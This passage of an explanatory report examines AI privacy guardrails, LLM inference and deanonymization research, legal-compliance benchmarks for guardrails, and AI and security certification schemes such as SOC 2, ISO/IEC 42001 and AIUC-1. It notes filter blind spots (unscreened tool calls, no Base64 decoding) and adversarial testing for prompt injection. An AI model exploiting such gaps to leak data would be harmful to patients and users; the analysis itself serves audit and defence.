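Suppose 100,000 messages pass through the guardrail and 2,000 of them, or 2%, contain an identifier. The filter catches 95% of those 2,000 (its *recall*), so it flags 1,900 and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 98,000 messages without identifiers (its *false-positive rate*), or 980. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that contain an identifier, is 1,900 out of 2,880, or about 66%.

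In general, if p is the share of messages with identifiers, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, which is a fact about the messages and not about the filter:

| Case (per 100,000 messages) | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1,900 | 100 | 980 | 66% |
| Identifiers in 0.2% of messages | 190 | 10 | 998 | 16% |
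| Identifiers in 20% of messages | 19,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 96% |
| More sensitive filter (recall 99%, false positives 5%) | 1,980 | 20 | 4,900 | 29% |
| Recall of 39% | 780 | 1,220 | 980 | 44% |

A vendor could truthfully report 95% recall in each of the first three cases, although a reviewer would find mostly false alarms in the second and almost no false alarms in the third. In the fourth case, the filter catches 80 more messages but raises 3,920 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra message caught. This trade-off helps explain why Google Cloud advises against its most sensitive setting for general content.

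*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector trained on one collection of clinical notes. When tested on nursing notes from a different collection, the detector found only 39% of the names, while older dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital that wants to know its detector's recall has to label a sample of its own messages and count how many of the labeled items the detector finds.

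The arithmetic so far counts identifiers, not people harmed. If the 100 missed messages are going to the right patients, they harm nobody. Suppose one message in 200 goes to the wrong person. Then ten of the 2,000 messages with identifiers are misdirected, and the filter catches nine or ten of them. It also interferes with about 1,890 correctly addressed messages, plus the 980 false alarms. Its precision for identifiers is 66%, but only about 0.3% of the flagged messages were going to the wrong person. Checking the recipient's address against the patient's record would probably work much better.

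The filter can also cause harm. If the hospital sets it to mask ages in summaries, a doctor could miss that a patient is four years old, which affects the dose of many drugs.

### Tools and logs

The arithmetic also holds only if the filter checks every message, and in one common setup it doesn't. Many AI systems act through *tools*, programs that a model can call to send an email or search a database, for example. According to AWS's documentation, the personal-data filter doesn't check what the model passes to a tool or what the tool returns. In AWS's example, the model passes a customer's email address to a tool, which writes it to a file unmasked.

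If the hospital's assistant sends its letters through an email tool, the filter doesn't check them. It does check the assistant's reply on the doctor's screen, even though the doctor has every right to see the patient's details. The developer can close this gap by submitting the tool's text to the guardrail as a separate step, which AWS supports. But someone has to know that the gap exists, and the hospital could truthfully tell an auditor that it had a guardrail that masks identifiers. (An assistant can also do harm through actions that disclose nothing at all, such as cancelling an appointment, and a data filter has no bearing on those.)

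If a customer logs requests to the model, the log always keeps the original request, even when the guardrail masks part of it, and AWS warns that blocked content appears there as plain text. An auditor may want the log as proof that the guardrail works, but it is also a new store of the data that the guardrail was supposed to remove. AWS directs customers to a separate feature for masking logs. The detection report returned to the customer's software also contains the original value, so that the software can use it. Google's service stores no content unless the customer turns logging on, but its "inspect only" mode is useless without logging.

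Model Armor also screens each message separately, so it never checks a patient's name in one message together with an illness in the next. It doesn't decode encoded text, such as text in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. Google offers to do the screening within a chosen region, which may satisfy a data residency rule but doesn't change what the filter can detect.

### Inferring what nobody wrote down

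A message can reveal something private without containing any listed identifier. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal traits from ordinary online comments. *SPARC* (2026) reports that the study used 520 real Reddit profiles and eight traits, and that the models didn't rely on having memorised the text in training.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI assistants give such clues away. The researchers built fictional users whose assistants had a memory of their habits and background, then added three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant answered a routine message, for example from someone booking a hotel. A second model read only that message and the reply, and guessed what the user might be hiding. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the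 rate at which the second model named the same fact when that fact wasn't in the assistant's memory.

When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five assistants (GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash) named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model could still infer it in 16.2% to 25.2%. For example, one assistant asked a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which suggests diabetes without naming it. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the privacy instruction did cut inference from 40.8% to 25.2%, and it barely changed the share of replies that met the user's stated needs.

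These percentages are somewhat generous. The researchers sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away, and the second model had three guesses. With one guess, the range was 13.0% to 21.0%. They also counted a fact as stated outright only if the reply contained a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". A reply that mentioned carrying insulin on a plane counted as a clue, although most readers would call that a plain statement. But a word filter would make the same mistake, so the experiment is a fair guide to what would happen if Amazon added a type for diagnoses. The filter would catch named illnesses but miss clues such as the refrigerator.

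Language models can also work out who wrote a text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts identifying details from a pseudonymous person's writing, searches for likely matches and reasons about the best candidates. At its best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it made were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. In one test, the system linked accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles.

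Clinical notes may be harder to match than forum posts, because patients don't usually write about their own hospital visits at such length under another name. Still, an expert assessing the risk under HIPAA today should take such matching systems into account, since they change what a recipient could do with a free-text note. A hospital using HIPAA's other route, Safe Harbor, can remain compliant by removing the same 18 identifiers as before, even if it has read the research.

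### Privacy as appropriate flow

A rival theory, *contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of the setting. To judge a flow, one has to know who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor can appropriately tell a patient about her diabetes, but the hospital violates her privacy if it tells her employer without her consent, even in the same words.

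A filter that checks only the wording has to treat both messages the same way, so it will block too much or too little. Better recall won't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the messages apart.

Researchers have turned the theory into tests. Huang and colleagues describe several, including one that checks whether an assistant reveals an employee's job-search meeting to their manager. Most such tests look for facts the assistant states outright, a limitation *InferPriv* was meant to address.

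The main weakness of contextual integrity is that norms are often unclear or disputed. Huang and colleagues count any inference of a sensitive fact as a violation unless one of the user's stated needs required the assistant to reveal it. Some users with high blood pressure would be glad if an assistant asked a restaurant for a low-salt meal unprompted, and wouldn't mind if the restaurant guessed their condition, but others would be furious. A company can't easily write a test for a norm that its customers disagree about. An information flow can also break a norm without hurting anyone, so contextual integrity can't replace a harm model, although it does account for the recipient, which the 31 data types leave out.

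The section of HIPAA that lists the 18 identifiers also sets a "minimum necessary" standard, which requires a hospital to work out which staff need which kinds of information for their jobs and to limit many disclosures to what the purpose requires. This standard is much closer to contextual integrity than to a list of data types. The personal-data filter resembles the list because software can match a list, whereas applying "minimum necessary" requires knowing the purpose of each message. Much of the gap between what the filter blocks and what causes harm therefore arises when engineers choose which part of the law to automate.

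### Whether guardrails can judge the law

Lawyers have the opposite complaint, that guardrails do too little about legal risk. Burt and colleagues point out that a chatbot can give misleading financial advice or discriminate against a protected group without using a forbidden word. They want legal teams to ask which risks a guardrail leaves uncovered, what evidence shows that it works and what happens when it fails, which are good questions about harm as well as liability.

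Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested the complaint in *Safety Compliance*. They broke the EU AI Act and the GDPR into chains of clauses and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write one permitted and one prohibited scenario for each chain. The guardrail had to tell which was which, so guessing would score 50%. They kept half of the scenarios for testing, 842 for the AI Act and 506 for the GDPR.

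Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, scored about 48% on both the AI Act and the GDPR, no better than guessing. Three other guardrails scored between 53% and 68%. General-purpose models, which weren't built for the task, scored 56% to 60% on the AI Act and 64% to 66% on the GDPR. The researchers then trained a small model on the other half of the scenarios, and it scored 67% on the AI Act and 77% on the GDPR.

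The result supports Burt and colleagues only weakly. Llama Guard screens for categories such as violence and hate, and wasn't made to apply the European law it was tested on. The test didn't include Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor. The scenarios are also open to doubt, because DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them and then classified only 59% and 64% of them correctly. It wrote each scenario from a specific clause, which may explain some of the errors, but many scenarios might have no clear answer. Three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 scenarios for each law and rated them highly for matching the legal text.

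More broadly, the researchers propose treating the two laws as "gold standards for LLM safety". They argue that the law is systematic, while the categories in existing guardrails are ad hoc. They have a point about the guardrails. Amazon has a category for insults and Google has one for harassment, but neither company's documentation bases its list on an account of who gets hurt. Laws at least go through public debate, and whoever breaks them is liable.

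But a guardrail can't apply a law without access to the facts. To enforce the GDPR's accuracy duty for the London patient with the false diabetes diagnosis, it would need to compare the summary with his real medical history, which is roughly what a grounding check does.

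## How standards become checklists and certificates

The last of the six questions on the hospital's checklist was whether the vendor holds a current security certificate. For an American software company, that often means a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations overseen by the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. The result isn't technically a certificate. Companies that sell SOC 2 software freely use the word "compliance" for it, but Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that examiners never do.

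### From scope to questionnaire

To get a SOC 2 report, the company that makes the hospital's assistant would first choose which of its systems the examination covers and which of five topics it includes (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). Only security is required. Processing integrity, which includes whether a system's output is complete and accurate, is the most relevant to whether a summary is right, but the company can leave it out. The company can also exclude suppliers, such as the cloud firm that runs the language model, and list tasks it expects customers to do. If one of those tasks is for the doctor to check summaries, the examination doesn't cover how well the doctor does it.

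The company then chooses its controls. The SOC 2 criteria are broad. They call for an assessment of risks to the company's own objectives, such as keeping its promises to customers, so a company that has promised only to keep records secure could meet the risk-assessment criterion without considering wrong doses. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", or suggestions about what to consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the controls don't have to address every point, and that the company and its auditor judge whether the controls materially meet the criterion. This flexibility is useful to a ten-person start-up, which can't run its security the way a bank does, but it also lets a company choose controls it already has.

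The auditor collects evidence that the controls exist and, in the more demanding version of the examination, that they worked over several months. Much of this involves sampling. Suppose the company closes the accounts of 5% of departing employees late. If the auditor checks 25 departures at random, the chance of finding no late closures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. With 60 departures, it falls to about 5%. Sampling works well for a control that leaves a record every time. However, the *Journal of Accountancy* article warns that auditors in a hurry may take the client's word on matters that need proper testing.

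The auditor then issues an opinion, which can be favourable even if the report lists individual tests that failed. Even a faultless audit covers only what the standard contains, and a line-by-line study of security standards found weaknesses in the standards themselves. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Sometimes a software provider brings the two together, and the Journal of Accountancy warns accountants that any deal limiting their control over scope, timing or evidence can threaten their independence.

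Finally, the hospital sends the vendor a questionnaire asking whether it has a SOC 2 report, and the vendor answers yes. That answer leaves out the scope, the excluded suppliers and the failed tests, which the hospital could find by reading the report.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of detail in questionnaires about the EU's AI Act. One company might have no measure of accuracy, another might test before launch but not afterwards, and a third might monitor its system without deciding what result would be unacceptable. All three could give similar answers, though each needs a different fix. The researchers built software that also reads the notes beside each answer, looking for words such as "roadmap" or "partially" that undercut a yes. On 41 answers about nine AI systems, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall,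 against 0.53 for the best alternative. The software can't find a fault that nobody wrote down, but this small test suggests that some of the missing detail is already in the paperwork.

### Reports that look alike

Dozens of companies sell software that gathers SOC 2 evidence automatically, and some promise a result in weeks or hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign the report, but some refer clients to networks of small firms that can. An auditor quoted in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* says any five reports from such a source are identical except for the client's logo. He works for a competitor, the audit firm Schellman, but the AICPA shares his concern.

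Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's guidance on copied examinations. A firm's examinations don't meet professional standards if they have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers who suspect this should compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. Five is a small sample for a firm that signs hundreds, but it should be enough to reveal copying. The bigger weakness is that the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review only once every three years.

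The best-known accusation concerns Delve, a compliance start-up once valued at $300 million. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes anonymous posts alleging that the company generated fake compliance reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve's founders deny the allegations, and Inc. reports that the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The accusations are unproven, so they can't show how common fabricated reports are. The template defence is also limited, because under the AICPA's guidance two companies shouldn't share a risk assessment, even if they can reasonably share the wording of a password policy.

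### Certifying the way a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is much closer to a harm model than SOC 2 is. It covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

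The standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose one vendor's assistant gives a wrong dose in one of every 10,000 summaries, and another's in one of every 100. Both vendors can hold the certificate if they measured and recorded the problem, decided what to do about it, and followed their own procedures. An auditor might object if the second vendor's policy set a stricter limit, but the vendor wrote that policy. The certificate is evidence that a company has a process for dealing with harm, but a hospital would still need the test results to know how the assistant behaves.

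It still makes sense to certify the process because developers often replace their models. A test of last year's model may reveal little about this year's, but a company that routinely tests every new model will probably test the next one. The certificate's value then depends on whether auditors can tell if a company follows its routine or has only written it down. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a newer standard that sets competence and impartiality requirements for certifying bodies.

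The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for SOC 2, which the accounting firm KPMG expects to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Comments are open until mid-January, according to Journal of Accountancy.

### Certifying how an agent behaves

Since 2025, companies have also been able to buy a certificate that involves testing an AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate.

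According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps. It then tests the agent adversarially for invented statements, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs, and an auditor reviews the evidence. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for outside tests at least every three months, covering topics such as high-risk advice, bias and deception. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that the certificate lasts 12 months and that a company has to keep up the tests to retain it.

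If the hospital added these tests to its six questions, its checklist would address every harm in the earlier table except an omitted allergy or abnormal result, because the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't name a test for omissions. Using that table's illustrative scores, weighted coverage would rise from 24% to 72%.

The number of tests behind a certificate is weak evidence of protection without the failure rate and the standard for passing. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its platforms had earned the certificate after more than 900 tests, and Business Wire reports more than 2,000 risk scenarios for products from the automation company UiPath. Even if an agent passed all 900 tests, and the tests resembled everyday use, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3 ÷ 900, or 0.33%. At that limit, a hospital that produces 5,000 summaries a week would have about 17 failures a week.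 The limit for any one kind of failure would be higher, because the 900 tests cover many kinds. But testers pick hard cases on purpose, so failures in ordinary use may be much rarer.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, describes other weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. A vendor can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the companies they rated.

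AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them an incentive that auditors who don't insure their clients lack, but it works only for harms that lead to insurance claims. A patient who receives the wrong dose and never learns that software was involved won't file a claim.

The three schemes differ as follows:

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
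|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over customer data | The organisation's management of AI | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Author | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Auditor | Accounting firm | Certification body | Firm that AIUC accredits |
| Tests for invented facts in summaries | Only if the company's own controls include them | The company decides how, and what result is acceptable | Yes |

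Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC are developing a joint certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is being piloted, and a full launch is expected in early 2027. The partners present it as a review of business risk, which overlaps with risk to patients but isn't the same.

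### Why form displaces substance

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them. A school or company gains legitimacy and money by having the expected offices and procedures, even if these don't help with the work. Since the procedures can also get in the way of the work, organisations tend to keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the results closely. Meyer and Rowan called this separation *decoupling*. A vendor that needs a SOC 2 report to win the hospital's contract is in this position, because it gets paid once it has the report, even if the controls prevent nothing. The article was theoretical and didn't measure how often decoupling happens.

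Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) adds a reason why auditors don't stop this. Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they check its own system of checks. Organisations respond by creating records that are easy to audit. Suppose the hospital requires doctors to approve each summary and logs every click. The auditor can verify that the log is complete, but the log would look the same if every doctor clicked after two seconds. Power drew on the rapid growth of auditing in Britain, including in hospitals and universities. He also described an opposite danger, in which the audit reshapes the work and staff come to care most about what the auditor measures. His examples make both processes plausible but don't show which is more common.

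The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what they had to do. Personnel managers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about a thousand federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated these structures as signs of fair treatment and deferred to them. Organisations had therefore helped to define what the law required of them.

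Of these three accounts, Edelman's has the strongest evidence because it rests on a large set of court decisions, which were made outside the companies. But a judge's deference doesn't prove that the employer discriminated, and most disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion. For AI, the theory predicts that courts hearing injured patients' cases would come to accept a certificate as proof of reasonable care, without asking whether the certified controls could have prevented the injury.

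Waldman applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws contain many vague duties, and in-house compliance staff and software vendors turn them into forms, training courses and audit trails. Executives and regulators may then mistake the paperwork for privacy. Waldman's evidence is qualitative, so it is better for showing how this can happen than for estimating how often it does. His point about vendors is easier to check, because researchers can compare a compliance product with the law it is supposed to implement.

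### Twelve checkers for one law

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* makes that comparison for online tools that help companies find out what the AI Act requires of them. The researchers found 45 tools and selected 12, partly for their popularity. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight of the 12 were questionnaires, and the researchers ran six imaginary cases through each of them to get 48 reports. The cases included software that reads employees' emotions, a tool for screening job applications and a spam filter. The researchers also checked which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

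Ten tools covered the articles that determine whether a use is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the seven articles that set requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity. None of the six questionnaires that adapt their questions to earlier answers covered any of these seven articles. Three tools covered the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. These products therefore most often leave out the parts of the law that most resemble a harm model. The researchers suggest this is because a few questions can establish a system's legal class, whereas a risk assessment requires evidence about data, testing and staff.

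The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", compared with roughly 13% to 23% in the largely scientific text collections the researchers used for comparison. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the reader no instruction, although most of those stated a legal duty. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers made sense. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on the newer GPT-5.

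The researchers conclude that relying on these tools may create a false sense of compliance. They didn't study any companies that had relied on one, so this is a reasonable worry rather than a finding. Some hedging in the tools' answers is also appropriate, because an answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. A tool advertised only as a way to identify a system's risk class has done its job once it does that, but a busy manager may file the result as though the compliance work were finished.

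### Routines that change conduct

Formal structures can also work as intended. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at US companies, choosing people whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers described legal compliance as a minimum and defined their job as meeting customers' expectations about how the company would use their data, even though American privacy statutes were patchy and the theories above might have predicted little more than paperwork. They credited the Federal Trade Commission, whose broad power over unfair and deceptive practices made it hard to know in advance what would be enough, and laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches. The growth of the profession also helped, because privacy officers could compare practices and point to what other companies did to win arguments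 with their own managers.

In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to Germany, Spain, France and the UK. They found that privacy officers were influential in Germany as well as the US, while those in Spain and France focused more on meeting regulators' formal requirements. If that is right, the amount of law matters less than whether it leaves professionals to work out solutions themselves or just has them complete forms.

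This evidence is weaker because the interviewees were describing their own success and the researchers had sought out leaders. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman therefore interviewed engineers and others who build products. Many thought of privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or encrypting data, and the privacy officers' broader ideas had often not reached them.

Both sets of interviewees may have been accurate, because a privacy officer can have strong views and the board's attention without ever seeing a product design. The difference probably depends on how much authority the officer has over the product. England's clinical safety officers would be a good group to study, because companies have to appoint one even if they don't want the advice. A researcher could count how often these officers have delayed a launch or made engineers change a design.

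## Whether compliance has made organisations more secure

Information security has relied on standards and audits for decades, so it has the longest record of what they achieve. A standard can leave gaps, and a company can get a certificate without meeting the standard. Several studies measure one or the other of these problems. Fewer test whether compliant organisations are breached less often, and their results are mixed.

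### Gaps in the standards

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020), looked for weaknesses in three US standards. One covers federal tax data, another covers the computer systems that run the electric grid, and the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers card payments. The researchers read each standard line by line and asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what the text required and nothing more. They found 148 security concerns and sorted them by four root causes:

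| Root cause | Tax data | Payment cards | Electric grid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process: the rule omits details that security depends on | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| Data vulnerability: following the rule leaves data exposed | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Ambiguous specification: readers could interpret the rule differently | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Unenforceable control: nobody can enforce the rule as written | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
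| All concerns | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| Controls in the standard | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |

For example, the tax standard lets technicians restore a backup after an attack without checking whether the attacker had already infected it. It also requires a review of access rules after any "significant change", but doesn't define the term. Its requirements for guards and badge checks make little sense for people who work from home.

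A few rules encourage weaker security. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, which makes people more likely to write them down. Under PCI DSS, an assessor had to carry out extra checks only if the company had installed an optional safeguard, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it. An expert on the grid standard said power companies could be fined even for weaknesses they found and reported themselves, which discourages them from looking.

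The researchers put 49 of the concerns to four outside experts, who confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. Experts could confirm a concern only if they had seen the problem or its effects in practice. The researchers had deliberately included most of the serious concerns, so the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for all 148. The experts confirmed 17 of 20 concerns about the tax data standard and 18 of 20 about the payment card standard, but only one of nine about the grid standards. The grid expert had helped write those standards, and pointed out that other documents in the series cover some of the gaps. He may have been defending his own work, but he also knew the rules better than the researchers did.

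The tax experts, who worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, rejected two concerns because the city already took precautions that the standard doesn't require, such as encrypting entire tax records. An organisation without those precautions could comply fully and still have both problems.

All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST insists that nobody should use them that way. Organisations also prepare for audits, so an auditor may find them more secure than usual. New York's compliance team spent about four months preparing for one inspection, and a payment-card assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs until the weeks before his visit.

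The retailer Target is the standard example of a company breached after being certified as compliant. Auditors certified it under PCI DSS in September 2013, and the breach came that November. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao put the loss at 40 million payment cards and blame insecure practices inside Target's network. The version of PCI DSS that Stevens and colleagues later examined protected only the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with almost no security elsewhere. They report that the next version adopted their recommendation to cover the whole network.

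Target's breach shows that a certified company can still be badly exposed, but one case can't show whether certified retailers are breached less often than others. The line-by-line study can't show this either, because it counted weaknesses in documents rather than breaches, and a standard with 46 weaknesses could still prevent thousands of attacks.

### What organisations add themselves

In *Above and Beyond* (2022), Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 security professionals in sectors such as government, healthcare and information technology. Ten thought compliance protected their organisation from most threats, 23 thought it didn't and seven were unsure. Thirty-seven said their organisation had added safeguards that compliance standards didn't require. The most common was multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password.

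Twelve respondents said that compliance fails against sophisticated attacks, and ten said the same of emerging threats. One said that published standards "serve only to resolve known or historic issues". Another estimated that compliance stops the easy threats, which make up about 80% of the total.

Almost all of these organisations did more than comply, which is evidence against the strongest version of the crowding-out claim. It doesn't show how much they would have done if they had spent less on compliance. One organisation in the 2020 study assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone, and some of those people could presumably have been looking for weaknesses. But money saved on compliance might not have gone to security. One respondent dismissed compliance as a way for leaders to cover themselves, but said it does make them invest.

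The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so people with strong views on compliance were probably more likely to take part. Respondents also judged for themselves what went beyond the rules. The researchers checked many of these judgments and agreed with nearly all of them, but some standards were too vague for them to decide.

The respondents' reasons for adding safeguards are less encouraging, because they suggest that many organisations analyse harm after it has happened. Without being asked about breaches, 21 of the 40 mentioned past security incidents as a motive. Some described incidents as useful because a public breach makes it easier to get a budget.

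### Certificates and enforcement

A company can also hold a certificate for a standard it doesn't meet. Most online shops never have an on-site PCI DSS audit. They fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pay an approved company to scan their website from outside every quarter. Only businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year may need an on-site audit.

Complaints about this system date back to at least 2007, when Vaas, in *Security Experts*, described merchants looking for the cheapest and easiest certificate they could get. Rahaman and colleagues tested the complaint by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner was supposed to be able to check. They bought scans from six services, priced from $250 to $2,995 a year.

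All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. Some found a flaw that should have meant automatic failure and issued the certificate anyway. None of the approved services detected SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form to read or change stored data.

Limits in scanning technology explain part of this, since four general-purpose scanners that the researchers also tried missed most of the same web-application flaws. But those limits can't explain why a service would find a serious flaw and still pass the shop. The merchant pays for the scan and wants a certificate, so a strict scanning company risks losing customers to a lenient one.

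The researchers also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shopping sites. They found that 94% had at least one violation of the standard, and 86% had one serious enough to disqualify the site. They didn't study on-site audits, so the results provide little evidence about large retailers such as Target. They also counted flaws, and many flawed sites may never have been attacked.

Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, conclude that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance. They report a success rate of 32% for PCI DSS, the card standard, compared with 92% for HIPAA, 87% for the GDPR and 70% for NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity.

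The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the four rates measure different things. Only the PCI DSS figure is a share of organisations found to be fully compliant. The NIS2 figure is the share of EU countries that the researchers expected to have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025. For HIPAA and the GDPR, they had no compliance data, so they started from the number of penalties:

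success rate = 1 − (penalties ÷ organisations × 10,000)

HIPAA had about 22 penalties in 2022 among 2.5 to 3 million organisations, which gives a compliance rate of 91% to 93%. The same formula would give a rate of 100% if the regulator issued no penalties at all. The factor of 10,000 is also arbitrary. With 1,000, the HIPAA rate would be about 99%, and with 100,000 it would be between 12% and 27%.

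Park and Hastings are more convincing on who enforces compliance. The bank that handles a merchant's card payments also polices the merchant's compliance, and it may lose the merchant's business if it imposes harsh penalties. Park and Hastings recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of who complies. Both measures would address the weakness that Rahaman and colleagues found, although neither study shows how many breaches the measures would prevent.

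### Breaches in hospitals

American hospitals are a good place to look for an effect on breaches because they must disclose many of them and an industry database records which security technologies they own. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) used such data to compare investments hospitals made before a breach with those made in response to one. The sample was 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

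The researchers estimated *hazard ratios*, which compare the rate of security failures in two otherwise similar groups. A ratio below 1 means fewer failures. In one version of the analysis, which measured investment in money, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower failure rate (a ratio of 0.960). For reactive investment, the ratio was 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If that holds outside hospitals, the many organisations that wait for an incident before adding safeguards may gain little security from them.

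Proactive investment seemed to achieve less under legal pressure. Where the law applied, the ratio for each unit of investment was 0.960 × 1.032, or about 0.991, so the reduction in failures shrank from 4% to about 1%. Temple University's summary suggests that a hospital under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats the hospital faces. This would be a clear example of crowding out, but the figures on spending and failures can't show how hospitals chose their safeguards.

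In the same analysis, the law itself was associated with a 79% lower failure rate (a ratio of 0.212) for a hypothetical hospital with no security investment, so the results don't show that the law made hospitals less secure. This advantage shrinks as investment grows. The law may have helped careful hospitals less than those that would otherwise have done very little. The analysis corrects statistically for hospitals' own choices about when to invest, but it can't rule out other differences between hospitals that were and weren't under legal pressure.

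In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Hospitals with more of the ten security technologies they counted, such as firewalls and encryption, were more likely to have a breach. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with roughly 40% higher odds of a breach.

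The researchers expected some hospitals to build security into their daily work and others to adopt it symbolically. They couldn't observe this difference directly, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The link between security technology and breaches grew stronger each year in the group they labelled symbolic, but didn't change significantly in the group they labelled substantive.

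The data don't fully justify calling the groups "symbolic" and "substantive". The model used breaches to form the groups, so one group could be expected to have a worse record. Smaller, older, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, which fits the theory. But a small hospital that takes security seriously might also have a poor record because it can't afford a security team. Teaching hospitals were mostly in the substantive group, the opposite of what the theory had predicted.

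There are also less troubling explanations for the link between technology and breaches. A hospital with better monitoring may notice more breaches, and Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one in ten is discovered. They also suggest that well-known security systems attract hackers. They checked whether hospitals were buying technology because of earlier breaches, but accounting for this made little difference to the results.

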